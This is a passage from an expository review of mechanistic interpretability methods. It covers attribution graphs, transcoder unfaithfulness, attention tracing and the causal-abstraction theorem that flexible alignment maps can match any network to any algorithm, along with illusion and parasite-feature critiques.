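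The researchers tested the graph in the original model by reversing one group of features at a time, setting each feature's activation to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its letter. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for writing "DA", as the graph implies. But reversing the features for writing "A" or "DA" had only a minor effect on the answer. For "A", the researchers saw an effect when they made the intervention five times as strong.

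The method guaranteed part of this agreement. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers overwrite the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer with values computed in advance, and they keep the attention patterns fixed. Direct effects within those layers therefore have to agree with the graph. If the graph has arrows from A to B and from B to C, the researchers learn more by checking whether changing A also changes C and the final output. Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers for each group and reported the range with the largest effect on the output, so the tests support the direction of an influence better than its size.

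Results for the sum 36 + 59 were mixed. When the researchers reversed Haiku's features for "ends in 6", the answer changed from 95 to 98, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9. When they reversed "ends in 9", the answer should have been 92, to match 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly identified the path responsible for the last digit but did not predict which digit would result.

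A rhyming couplet provided a more demanding test. Haiku was given a first line ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", trying one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. This test measures the original model's output several words after the intervention, which the overwriting does not determine. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

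### How well the graphs predict perturbations

Case studies cannot show how often a graph's arrows are right, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph in the original model and measured the effect on later features. They then compared these effects with the influences in the graph, ignoring whether they were positive or negative. The rank correlation averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly.

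A stricter test is to apply the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model, then compare all the resulting changes. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4 (0 means a perfect match). The discrepancy grew from layer to layer, and the changes diverged more in size than in direction. Larger transcoders imitated the MLP outputs more accurately, but their responses to perturbations were no more faithful, and there were signs that they were slightly less so.

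These results suggest that an arrow between nearby layers is fairly reliable, but a long chain of arrows needs to be tested separately. They come from the research model, so they don't establish how accurate the graphs for Haiku are.

Lindsey and colleagues present only successful cases, from the quarter or so of prompts on which their graphs were informative. Ameisen and colleagues attribute failures to several causes besides error nodes. The graphs do not explain attention. They also include only active features, although an answer may depend on other features being suppressed. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally active, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. A graph of a confident wrong answer would omit these features unless the researchers already knew to include them. Pruned graphs are still complicated, and connections that hold across all prompts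 are hard to interpret. They also warn that the stand-in may reach the right result by a different mechanism from the model's.

### The same output by a different route

Ameisen and colleagues call this problem mechanistic unfaithfulness. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how it can arise in a network that returns the absolute value of each input number. For each number x, the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers these two features. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature for it:

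p · ReLU(λ p·x − b).

This feature lets the transcoder handle p with one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The original network treats p like any other input.

Suppose that λ is 1 and b is 2. On p itself, p·x is 3, the feature's activation is 1, and the output is p. If we raise the second input from 1 to 1.5, the activation becomes 1.5 and the first three outputs all become 1.5 (assuming the ordinary features stay off). The correct values are 1, 1.5 and 1. The transcoder gives the correct output on p, but it wrongly implies that the first output depends on the second input.

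As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to also match the MLP's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This removed the memorised feature in the toy model. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model.

Olah also notes that a transcoder can depart only so far from the model's computation, because it has to reproduce the result of every layer, much as a sorting program would have to match another program's memory after every step. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained, because features at an early layer can produce the results of later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a two-layer network with four inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and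 the second layer computes whether both are true. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features detected the inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output.

We could distinguish the original network from the stand-in with an intervention that erases the results of the first two comparisons before they reach the second layer. The original network could then no longer answer "true", but the stand-in still would.

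The training objective encourages this shortcut because it penalizes one feature that writes to two layers less than two features that follow the network's steps. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, about 1.41, while two features that each write to one layer with strength 1 have lengths that add up to 2.

In real models, the evidence is less direct. When Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, recites the MIT software licence, it predicts "sell" at the end of a list of verbs. Separate transcoders for each layer suggest that this prediction comes from general features for lists of verbs combined with a few memorised ones, while a cross-layer transcoder suggests almost pure memorisation. Either account could be wrong, because nobody has an independent record of what the model does.

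The same property makes cross-layer graphs easier to read. In a pair of sample graphs for the same prompt, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a chain of seven features for "Copenhagen" collapsed into features at the first layer in the cross-layer graph. Merging the chain is harmless if it only repeats the same information, but Ameisen and colleagues saw "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph hides.

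### Explaining attention

Freezing attention can leave the most important step out of a graph. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model took information from that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing explanation. An attention head gives each pair of token positions a score, and the score determines how much information moves between them. If the activations at both positions are sums of features, the score is also a sum:

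score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i(q) · a_j(k) · v_iᵀ W v_j,

plus terms for biases and errors. Here q is the position that receives information, k is the position it may come from, v_i is the direction of feature i, and W is a matrix of the head's weights. Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features.

For "Aunt Sally", the largest terms showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku stopped copying the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. To get this effect, they had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. This suggests that other heads normally compensate.

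Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads respond when the stated colour fits the object, and others when it does not. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with "yellow", as might be expected.

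With this extension, influences through the MLP layers are no longer linear, because Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders to keep track of individual heads. The method also explains the score for one position but doesn't automatically explain why that position scored higher than the others. Among newer tools, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) offers an interactive view of individual heads. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a team at Fudan University has added attention nodes to graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. Draye and colleagues' open library can train a cross-layer transcoder for a billion-parameter model in 17 hours on eight high-end chips, but its graphs still use frozen attention.

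### Neurons or learned features?

Another way to reduce the gap between graph and network is to use the network's own neurons as nodes. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than transcoder features on all their measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) revisited the question in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* by comparing the features of 13 open transcoders with individual neurons. They counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if it read from and wrote to nearly the same directions as one neuron.

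In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, neuron features accounted for 58 percent of feature activations in the smallest model and 83 percent in the largest. They also made up at least 40 percent of attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder but one. The remaining features varied more between training runs and matched the MLP's Jacobian poorly. Many of them still had readable meanings, which makes them particularly risky because a person can easily label such a node even if nothing in the network corresponds to it.

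Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a stand-in from neurons, keeping only the most active ones at each layer. It performed badly on its own. After they trained a linear correction to its output, it reproduced the original model's predictions better than the transcoders did, but was still worse at reproducing the MLP outputs. Part of the advantage may come from the correction's training, which directly rewarded accurate predictions.

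Transcoder features are sometimes better nodes than neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but harder to interpret across their full range. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 76 percent of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Early layers also contain far fewer neuron features. A graph made of neurons still depends on pruning, labels and an account of attention.

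### Does the graph find better places to intervene?

An accurate graph should help researchers choose interventions better than simpler methods do. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tested this in FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion model that turns random noise into an image in four steps. They trained transcoders for the MLP layers in the model's early blocks. Each graph explains the activation of one feature at one step, not the whole image. For features in the image-processing part of the model, other features accounted for 46 percent of the activation being explained, and error nodes accounted for 30 percent.

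In these graphs, the share of influence from the text-processing part fell from 90 percent at the first step to 5 percent at the last, so changing text features should matter only early on. Mazur and colleagues suppressed text features for "cat" and judged the finished images. Suppressing them during the first two steps removed the cat from 72 percent of images, while doing so during the last two steps never removed it. Only the layer containing the altered feature used a transcoder, so almost all of the computation ran in the original network.

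A second experiment compared using the graph to choose features with other ways of choosing them. When asked for a white stop sign, the model tends to draw a red one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red areas, either alone or with three other features. An annotator then labelled the images without knowing which method had produced them.

| Suppressed features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
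|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 1% |
| The red feature | 56% | 0% |
| The red feature and three often active with it | 77% | 22% |
| The red feature and three from its graph | 82% | 14% |

The three features chosen from the graph worked much better than the red feature alone. On colour, they also did better than features that are often active together with the red feature, but the difference was not statistically significant. They destroyed the object less often than those features did. The comparison slightly favours the graph, because its three features had already worked on three of the eight prompts in an earlier experiment.

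## Could any network be matched to any algorithm?

A researcher can match almost any network to any algorithm for the same task if the alignment map can be as complex as needed. A complex enough map can carry out the algorithm itself, in which case even a perfect score is very little evidence about the network. The proof dates from 2025, but decades earlier philosophers had raised a similar worry that a rock or a wall could be said to run almost any program.

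### Rocks and walls

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so we can use "A" for its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" for the rest. Under this mapping the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does. Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, makes a similar point about the wall behind him. Some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so on the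 textbook definition of computation the wall is running WordStar.

Chalmers replies that a matching history is not enough, because the machine's rules also cover what would happen in other circumstances. If the system were in state A, however it got there, it would have to move to B. A rock in slightly different weather might do something else. The rules may also cover states the machine never enters on this run, which Putnam's mapping ignores.

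This stricter requirement is easy to meet if the machine has no inputs. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably steps through 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's steps stand for A, B, A, B. If the machine also has a rule that C leads to D, we let steps 1 and 2 with the dial at 2 stand for C and D. If the rock were in C, it would then move to D. Chalmers concludes that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

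As Geiger, Harding and Icard describe it, his solution is to consider machines whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. Shagrir examines whether theories of this kind still allow one system to implement several computations at once. Searle accepts that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection is that computation is not a physical feature like mass, because a physical state counts as computational only when someone interprets it that way.

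Causal abstraction already includes Chalmers's requirements. Each variable has its own part of the network, and interchange interventions test what would happen if the variable had a different value. The rock fails this test, but a flexible enough alignment map can make a neural network pass it.

### The theorem

In distributed alignment search (DAS), a rotation redescribes a layer's activations before each swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any invertible function φ in its place:

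h′ = φ⁻¹( P₀·φ(h(b)) + P₁·φ(h(s)) ).

As before, P₁ takes the variable's coordinates from the source s, and P₀ takes the rest from the base b. The theorem states that some φ makes the network and the algorithm agree under every interchange intervention if five conditions hold:

1. The inputs could be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
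3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these conditions requires the network to compute its answers the way the algorithm does, and most are plausible for real networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a randomly initialised transformer almost certainly meets the second condition. They also tested 1.28 million inputs on a small trained network and found no two that produced the same activations. The third condition can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though earlier research suggests it usually holds in practice.

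The proof requires every input to produce distinct activations. The map can then translate those activations into coordinates that each identify the input on their own. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer. No ordinary run of the network produces this mixture of coordinates, so the map can translate it back into any unused activations, including some that make the network give the required answer.

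### A map that does the work

The two-unit network that computes "x1 and x2" is small enough to show the trick in full. It outputs True if its hidden units, h1 and h2, sum to more than 1.8.

One algorithm first checks whether x1 and x2 are equal, stores the result in a variable E, and answers True if they are equal and x1 is 1. It gives the right answer on all four inputs. To match it to the network, we number the inputs and have the map translate each input's pair of hidden values into that input's number, written twice.

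| Input | Hidden units | After translation |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| (0,1) | −0.34, 0.94 | 2, 2 |
| (1,0) | 0.94, 0.34 | 3, 3 |
| (1,1) | 0.60, 1.28 | 4, 4 |

We let the first coordinate stand for E. With base (1,0) and source (0,0), the algorithm takes "equal" from the source and x1 = 1 from the base, so it outputs True. In the network, the swap produces the coordinates (1,3). No input produces that pair, so we can choose to map it back to the hidden values 1 and 1. These add up to 2, and the network outputs True.

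There are 12 such mixed pairs. The algorithm answers True for three of them and False for nine, and we can choose suitable unused hidden values for each. In the other four cases the base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing and the network gives its usual correct answer. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 100 percent.

A rotation cannot do this. For base (1,0) and source (0,0), swapping one rotated coordinate never raises h1 + h2 above about 1.35, whatever the angle, so the network outputs False. Swapping both coordinates gives the network's output for the source, which is also False. The nonlinear map succeeds only because we computed the algorithm's outputs in advance and stored them in the map.

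### Matching networks that cannot do the task

Proving that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps by gradient descent and tested them on new swaps. For the nonlinear maps, they used reversible networks, which guarantee that the original activations can be recovered exactly.

The first test used the two pairs of objects from the original DAS experiments. With a rotation, the algorithm that makes both comparisons separately again fitted the early layers of a trained network well and the third layer much worse. With a nonlinear map, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. The usual explanation for the linear result is that the two comparisons have merged by the third layer. That explanation therefore depends on assuming that the network stores them linearly.

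The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80 percent on a randomly initialised network, where guessing would give about 50 percent.

For the algorithm that stores only the first object's identity, every kind of map had an IIA near 50 percent. A nonlinear map trained on only 1,000 swaps reached over 99 percent on those swaps, but with 1.28 million it could not get beyond 55 percent even on its training data. The researchers suspect that the map was too small for the lookup it needed. In the first layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both comparisons were about 20 times closer together than the closest inputs that did not, which makes individual objects hard to tell apart. The theorem guarantees a match for this algorithm too, but the structure of the trained network made that match hard to learn.

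The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the correct completion is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other person's name.

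Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet a nonlinear map fitted the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. It could also match the algorithm to the two smaller models that failed to learn the task, though less accurately after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which would make the necessary information harder to extract.

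A network that fails a task can still have a perfect IIA, because swapping activations between two different prompts creates a mixture that the map can translate into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The network's own ability affects IIA only when the swap changes nothing, as when the base and the source are the same prompt, which rarely happens when researchers pair prompts at random. Researchers should therefore report the network's accuracy without swaps alongside IIA.

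### Keeping the map linear

The simplest remedy is to allow only rotations. This restriction is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks store concepts as directions or flat subspaces of their activations. There is some reason to expect this, since each layer starts by taking weighted sums and can easily use information stored this way.

The restriction worked well in one experiment by Sutter and colleagues. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is True if pair 2 and at least one other pair match. An "expanded" algorithm checks whether pairs 1 and 2 both match and whether pairs 2 and 3 both match, then combines the results with "or". A "factored" algorithm checks whether pair 2 matches and whether either of the others does, then combines the results with "and". The researchers trained a separate network to run each algorithm and tested both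 algorithms on both networks.

| Algorithm the network runs | Its IIA with a linear map | The other algorithm's IIA with a linear map | Gap with a nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | almost none |
| Factored | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | none |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks, and nonlinear maps could not. But the training had forced each variable into its own group of units, which guaranteed that a linear map would suffice. The experiment doesn't show that networks store variables this way when they aren't trained to.

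Some networks do not represent information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that use a vector's direction to encode the symbol and its length to encode the symbol's position. If the same symbol appears twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no rotation can separate them. One study found a nonlinear representation of the board in a language model trained on the board game Othello, but later research found a linear one.

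Other apparent exceptions are compatible with the hypothesis. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, for example, but a circle lies in a plane, so DAS can swap it if the variable is given two dimensions. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that they knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable stored nonlinearly. Since most searches assume linear storage, the lack of examples is weak evidence that there are none.

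Restricting the map to rotations also doesn't guarantee that a match is real. In Pythia, the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps too had learned part of the task. Linear maps can also produce false matches through pathways the network does not normally use. *Parasite Features* (2026) is about such spurious pathways.

### Charging for complexity

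Researchers could allow nonlinear maps but require a complex map to be accurate enough to justify its added complexity. The older debate about rocks includes a similar reply. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, points out that by Putnam's reasoning a list of consecutive integers implements any computation, since step N can correspond to the number N. Such a mapping just lists the computation's steps, so someone must already have carried out the computation to write the mapping.

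The lookup table grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs. For one variable and n inputs, it needs an entry for each of the n² − n mixed pairs, which means 12 entries for the two-unit network and nearly a million for 1,000 inputs. A rotation that isolates a real variable stays the same size however many inputs there are.

Pythia's training history suggests that the complexity of the map is informative. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the name task after about 3,000 steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later in training, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy. So training made the algorithm easier to find, as we would expect if the model was learning something like it.

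No one has settled how heavily to penalise complex alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to an earlier debate over probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can memorise the property instead of finding it. Researchers tried measuring how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and counting the information needed to describe the probe, but they never agreed on one solution. The same choices arise for alignment maps. A heavy penalty would exclude lookup tables but might also exclude a network's real nonlinear code, while a light penalty would let some lookup tables through.

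Nonlinear methods have improved on earlier scores for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Their higher IIA could mean that they found variables that rotations miss, or that they did more of the computation themselves.

### New inputs and random networks

A lookup table has no entries for new inputs, so a natural way to check whether the map is acting as one is to test it on new inputs. The main Pythia experiments used new test sentences that reused the names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map no longer worked on the randomly initialised model, which shows that its earlier match there had depended on the particular names. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still worked perfectly, and a linear map worked reasonably well.

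New inputs do not always expose a false match. In the task with two pairs of objects, the researchers generated the test inputs at random, so these were also new, yet the random network still scored over 80 percent. In the task with three pairs, nonlinear maps matched the wrong algorithm on new inputs. Those networks had to compare objects to solve the task, and a flexible map could recombine the results into the other algorithm's variables. The map had learned a general rule that the network did not use. Testing on new names was more demanding because the map could have memorised the old ones.

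Random networks are a useful baseline for the power of a map. If an eight-layer map can match an untrained model to an algorithm, an equally good match on a trained model is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. But this comparison does not identify which of two algorithms a trained network runs. A random network can also be an unfairly difficult baseline, because it preserves input details that training may compress or discard. The small Pythia models were easier to match before training than after.

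### Constraints from theory

Researchers could also use an independent theory to decide in advance what a good map must do. For example, linguists analyse many English questions and relative clauses as having the same structure, in which a phrase has moved and left a gap. If a language model treats them alike, a map learned on questions should also work on relative clauses. There is no reason to expect a lookup table fitted to questions to pass that test. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald that reports shared structure across such constructions.

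This approach works only where a good theory exists, and a network may solve the task in a way the theory does not describe. Failure to transfer could mean that the map is false, or that the network uses separate mechanisms where linguists see one. A more general restriction to "natural" states would not rely on a particular theory, but Chalmers doubts that anyone can find an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would suffice.

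### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but still define implementation without restricting the map. In their view, a causal explanation should show us how to control a system and what would happen if things were different. Even a contrived map does this for the questions we can answer with the algorithm. It specifies which internal changes will produce each result, and it lets us change one variable without changing the others. They suggest reading the proof as a method for controlling a network through any algorithm we choose.

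However, they overstate how hard such maps are to find. They write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but Sutter and colleagues learned nearly perfect nonlinear maps for several other algorithms.

The control is also less impressive than it sounds. In the two-unit network, we made the answer True by choosing hidden values that already led to True. We knew from the map when to choose them, but only because we had already run the algorithm ourselves.

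Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that a true claim of implementation may explain very little. If we cared only about one fixed network and a complete list of its inputs and outputs, they find it hard to see what more we could ask for. But we usually observe a small sample of a network's behavior and want to predict the rest, and a task such as summarising text has no complete list of cases. We may also want to know how the network will behave after more training.

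They illustrate this with a child who can judge whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work for up and down arrows that the child can tell apart. If it doesn't, the original explanation was too broad.

For neural networks, they cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to find causal variables and then predicted how models would behave on altered versions of a task. An altered price-checking task, for instance, might give prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Models tended to answer correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used. A successful prediction of this kind is better evidence for a map than another high IIA on the original prompts, because the map was not fitted to the new cases.

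Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that an explanatory map must use representations "native to how the system works", so that new inputs lead to the right internal values without help from the map. They also favour simple, general algorithms, since people and neural networks both tend to learn compact solutions. But they offer no way to recognise a native representation in advance. They also expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

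## Can a graph pass the tests and still misdescribe the network?

A graph can pass interchange tests and still misdescribe the network. Unrestricted alignment maps can match any network to any algorithm, but the problem also arises when the map is a rotation or only slightly more flexible than one. Sometimes swapping activations works through a pathway the network does not normally use, so the graph contains a variable with no role in ordinary processing. In other cases, several incompatible graphs pass the same tests, and the scores give no reason to prefer one of them.

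### A swap through an idle pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network that copies a number. For an input x, its three hidden units are h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and its output is

y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x.

Only h3 carries the number to the output. The unit h1 varies with the input, but nothing downstream uses it. The unit h2 could change the output, but it is zero on every input.

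Now suppose a researcher looks for the copied number in a single direction, v, that points halfway between h1 and h2. A swap along v changes the hidden units to

h′ = h(b) + [v·h(s) − v·h(b)]·v, where v = (1, 1, 0)/√2.

The table shows several swaps for the base x = 1 and the source x = 5.

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no swap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, no swap | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
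| Swap h3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap along v | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Swap h1 and h2 completely | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The swap along v makes the network output the source's number for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100 percent. But it leaves h3 unchanged. It takes the difference between the inputs in h1, which doesn't affect the output, and writes part of it into h2, which is normally silent. Replacing both h1 and h2 with their source values doesn't change the output, even though v lies entirely within those two units.

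Makelov and colleagues also describe the same effect as a cancellation. The output can be written as

y = (h1 + h2) − (h1 − h2) + h3,

which is x − x + x on an ordinary input. The swap along v replaces only the first term, so the first two terms no longer cancel.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLP layers. An MLP layer's hidden activations affect the rest of the model only through one weight matrix, and changes along many directions don't alter that matrix's output. In GPT-2 small, they used DAS on the task about Mary and John and found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, though Wang and colleagues' circuit analysis found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. DAS also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Makelov and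 colleagues' further experiments on the mechanism supported this second direction's role.

The same effect may explain the finding that researchers can edit a fact by changing one layer's weights, whether or not that layer stores the fact. For example, a small change can make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to a swap along one direction, so it could work by activating an idle pathway.

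### Illusion or discovery?

To detect these cases, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a part that has no effect on the output of the next weights and a part that does. They then swap activations along the second part alone. If most of the effect disappears, they call the original direction an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test can reject the right answer. Everyone agrees that h3 carries the number in the copying network. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this part raises the output from 1 to 1.8, so only 20 percent of the effect remains.

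The counterexample depends on whether the vector is rescaled. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, and Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales such vectors to length 1. They expect rescaling to increase the loss, but the swap then gives an output of exactly 5, which removes the loss. The idle direction v also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40 percent of its effect, more than h3 does. So neither version of the test separates the two directions in this network.

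Wu and colleagues' general argument does not depend on the counterexample. The inputs determine how a layer's activations vary, and that variation need not avoid directions that have no effect through the later weights. A direction that represents a real variable will usually overlap partly with those directions.

They also question the evidence from GPT-2. The directions in the MLP layers had an IIA of at most 4.2 percent, although GPT-2 solves 91.6 percent of the prompts. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much a swap reduced the logit difference, which can shrink without the answer changing. Those directions fail by the usual standard, so the GPT-2 experiment does not show that a wrong variable can get a high IIA.

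Wu and colleagues prefer to call the idle pathway a discovery about the network, since the copying network does compute x − x + x. They are right that a swap along v has the predicted effect. But setting h1 and h2 to zero never changes the output, while setting h3 to zero makes the output zero. We can use a graph that places the copied number in v to control the network, but the graph is wrong about what carries the number when nobody intervenes.

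### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* raises the same concern about directions that are active in ordinary use. Suppose a language model correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and we add one neuron that registers whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior doesn't change. An alignment map can now combine the new neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping the combined variable between a sentence about a man and one about a woman changes the verb, as if the model used gender to choose between "is" and "are".

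The paper calls such a variable a parasite feature. It needs a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, and a steering direction, which changes the output. The alignment map joins the two, although they are unrelated in the network's own computation. In Makelov and colleagues' case, the first direction has no effect downstream and the second is inactive on ordinary inputs. A parasite feature requires neither condition, since the model may use the gender direction to choose pronouns and the steering direction for verbs on ordinary inputs.

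For any invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate changes the activations to

h′ = h(b) + [r·(h(s) − h(b))]·w.

The swap reads from the two inputs along the direction r and writes along w. A rotation forces r and w to be the same, but a general linear map only requires r·w = 1, so the swap can read along one direction and write along another.

Suppose the first coordinate is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the second is −3 for every singular subject. The model writes a plural verb if the second coordinate is positive. The base (−1, −3) is about a man and the source (1, −3) is about a woman. Let r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 3). The source and base differ by 2 along r, so the swap adds 2·(1, 3) to the base and gives (1, 3), which makes the verb plural. With a rotation instead, the swap can raise the second coordinate by at most half the gap in the first, from −3 to −2, so the verb stays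 singular.

The paper proves that a linear map can always create such a false variable if both directions exist and the two groups of inputs are compact enough. The groups must be compact because the map amplifies small differences as well as large ones, and a swap between two sentences about men should not change the verb. The paper also proves a version for rotations, which cannot amplify differences, so the gap between the groups must be large compared with the distance the activations have to move.

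### A rule that no model follows

The researchers tested the false gender rule, that a man takes a singular verb and a woman a plural one, on Pythia-1B. The prompts were short phrases with singular subjects, such as "The man next to the counter". The alignment maps were slightly more flexible than the rotations in ordinary DAS. The researchers rotated the activations, applied a further linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and swapped one of those two. After the maps were trained on 400 pairs, these swaps strongly shifted the verb on new sentences. Rotations alone had some effect but were less consistent.

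The pattern was similar in Qwen2-1.5B, another open model. At the best layer, the richer map multiplied the odds of the verb that the false rule predicts by about 17 on average, while a rotation multiplied them by about 8. In GPT-2 medium, however, rotations did just as well: a rotation multiplied the odds by about 13 and the richer map by about 12. The researchers don't know why. These results suggest that using only rotations reduces the risk but does not remove it.

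They found another such rule in Llama 3.1 8B. The model read sentences like "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged their sentiment. A swap that changed only whether the subject was entertainment or food multiplied the odds of the researchers' chosen sentiment over its opposite by about 37. The test used words that were not in the map's training data.

These rules are harmless in practice because no researcher would propose them. Pythia's ordinary output also contradicts the gender rule, since the model writes "is" after "the woman". A parasite feature is more dangerous if it imitates a variable the network could plausibly use.

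### The missing carry

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark proposes that Llama 3.1 8B, which gets more than 99 percent of two-digit sums right, has a variable for carrying a 1, as in the method taught in school. If the variable exists, we should be able to replace its value in 27 + 64, which is 1, with its value in 18 + 11, which is 0, and change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

Rotations did not locate a place in the model where this worked. The slightly richer maps did, and their IIA at the best layer was high enough that a researcher might have claimed to have found the carry. *Parasite Features* gives three reasons to think that claim would have been wrong.

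The researchers first removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.12 percent on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The loss may be slightly more than noise, but it is far too small for a variable the model relies on, because almost half of these sums need a carry and a model that had lost the carry should get many of them wrong.

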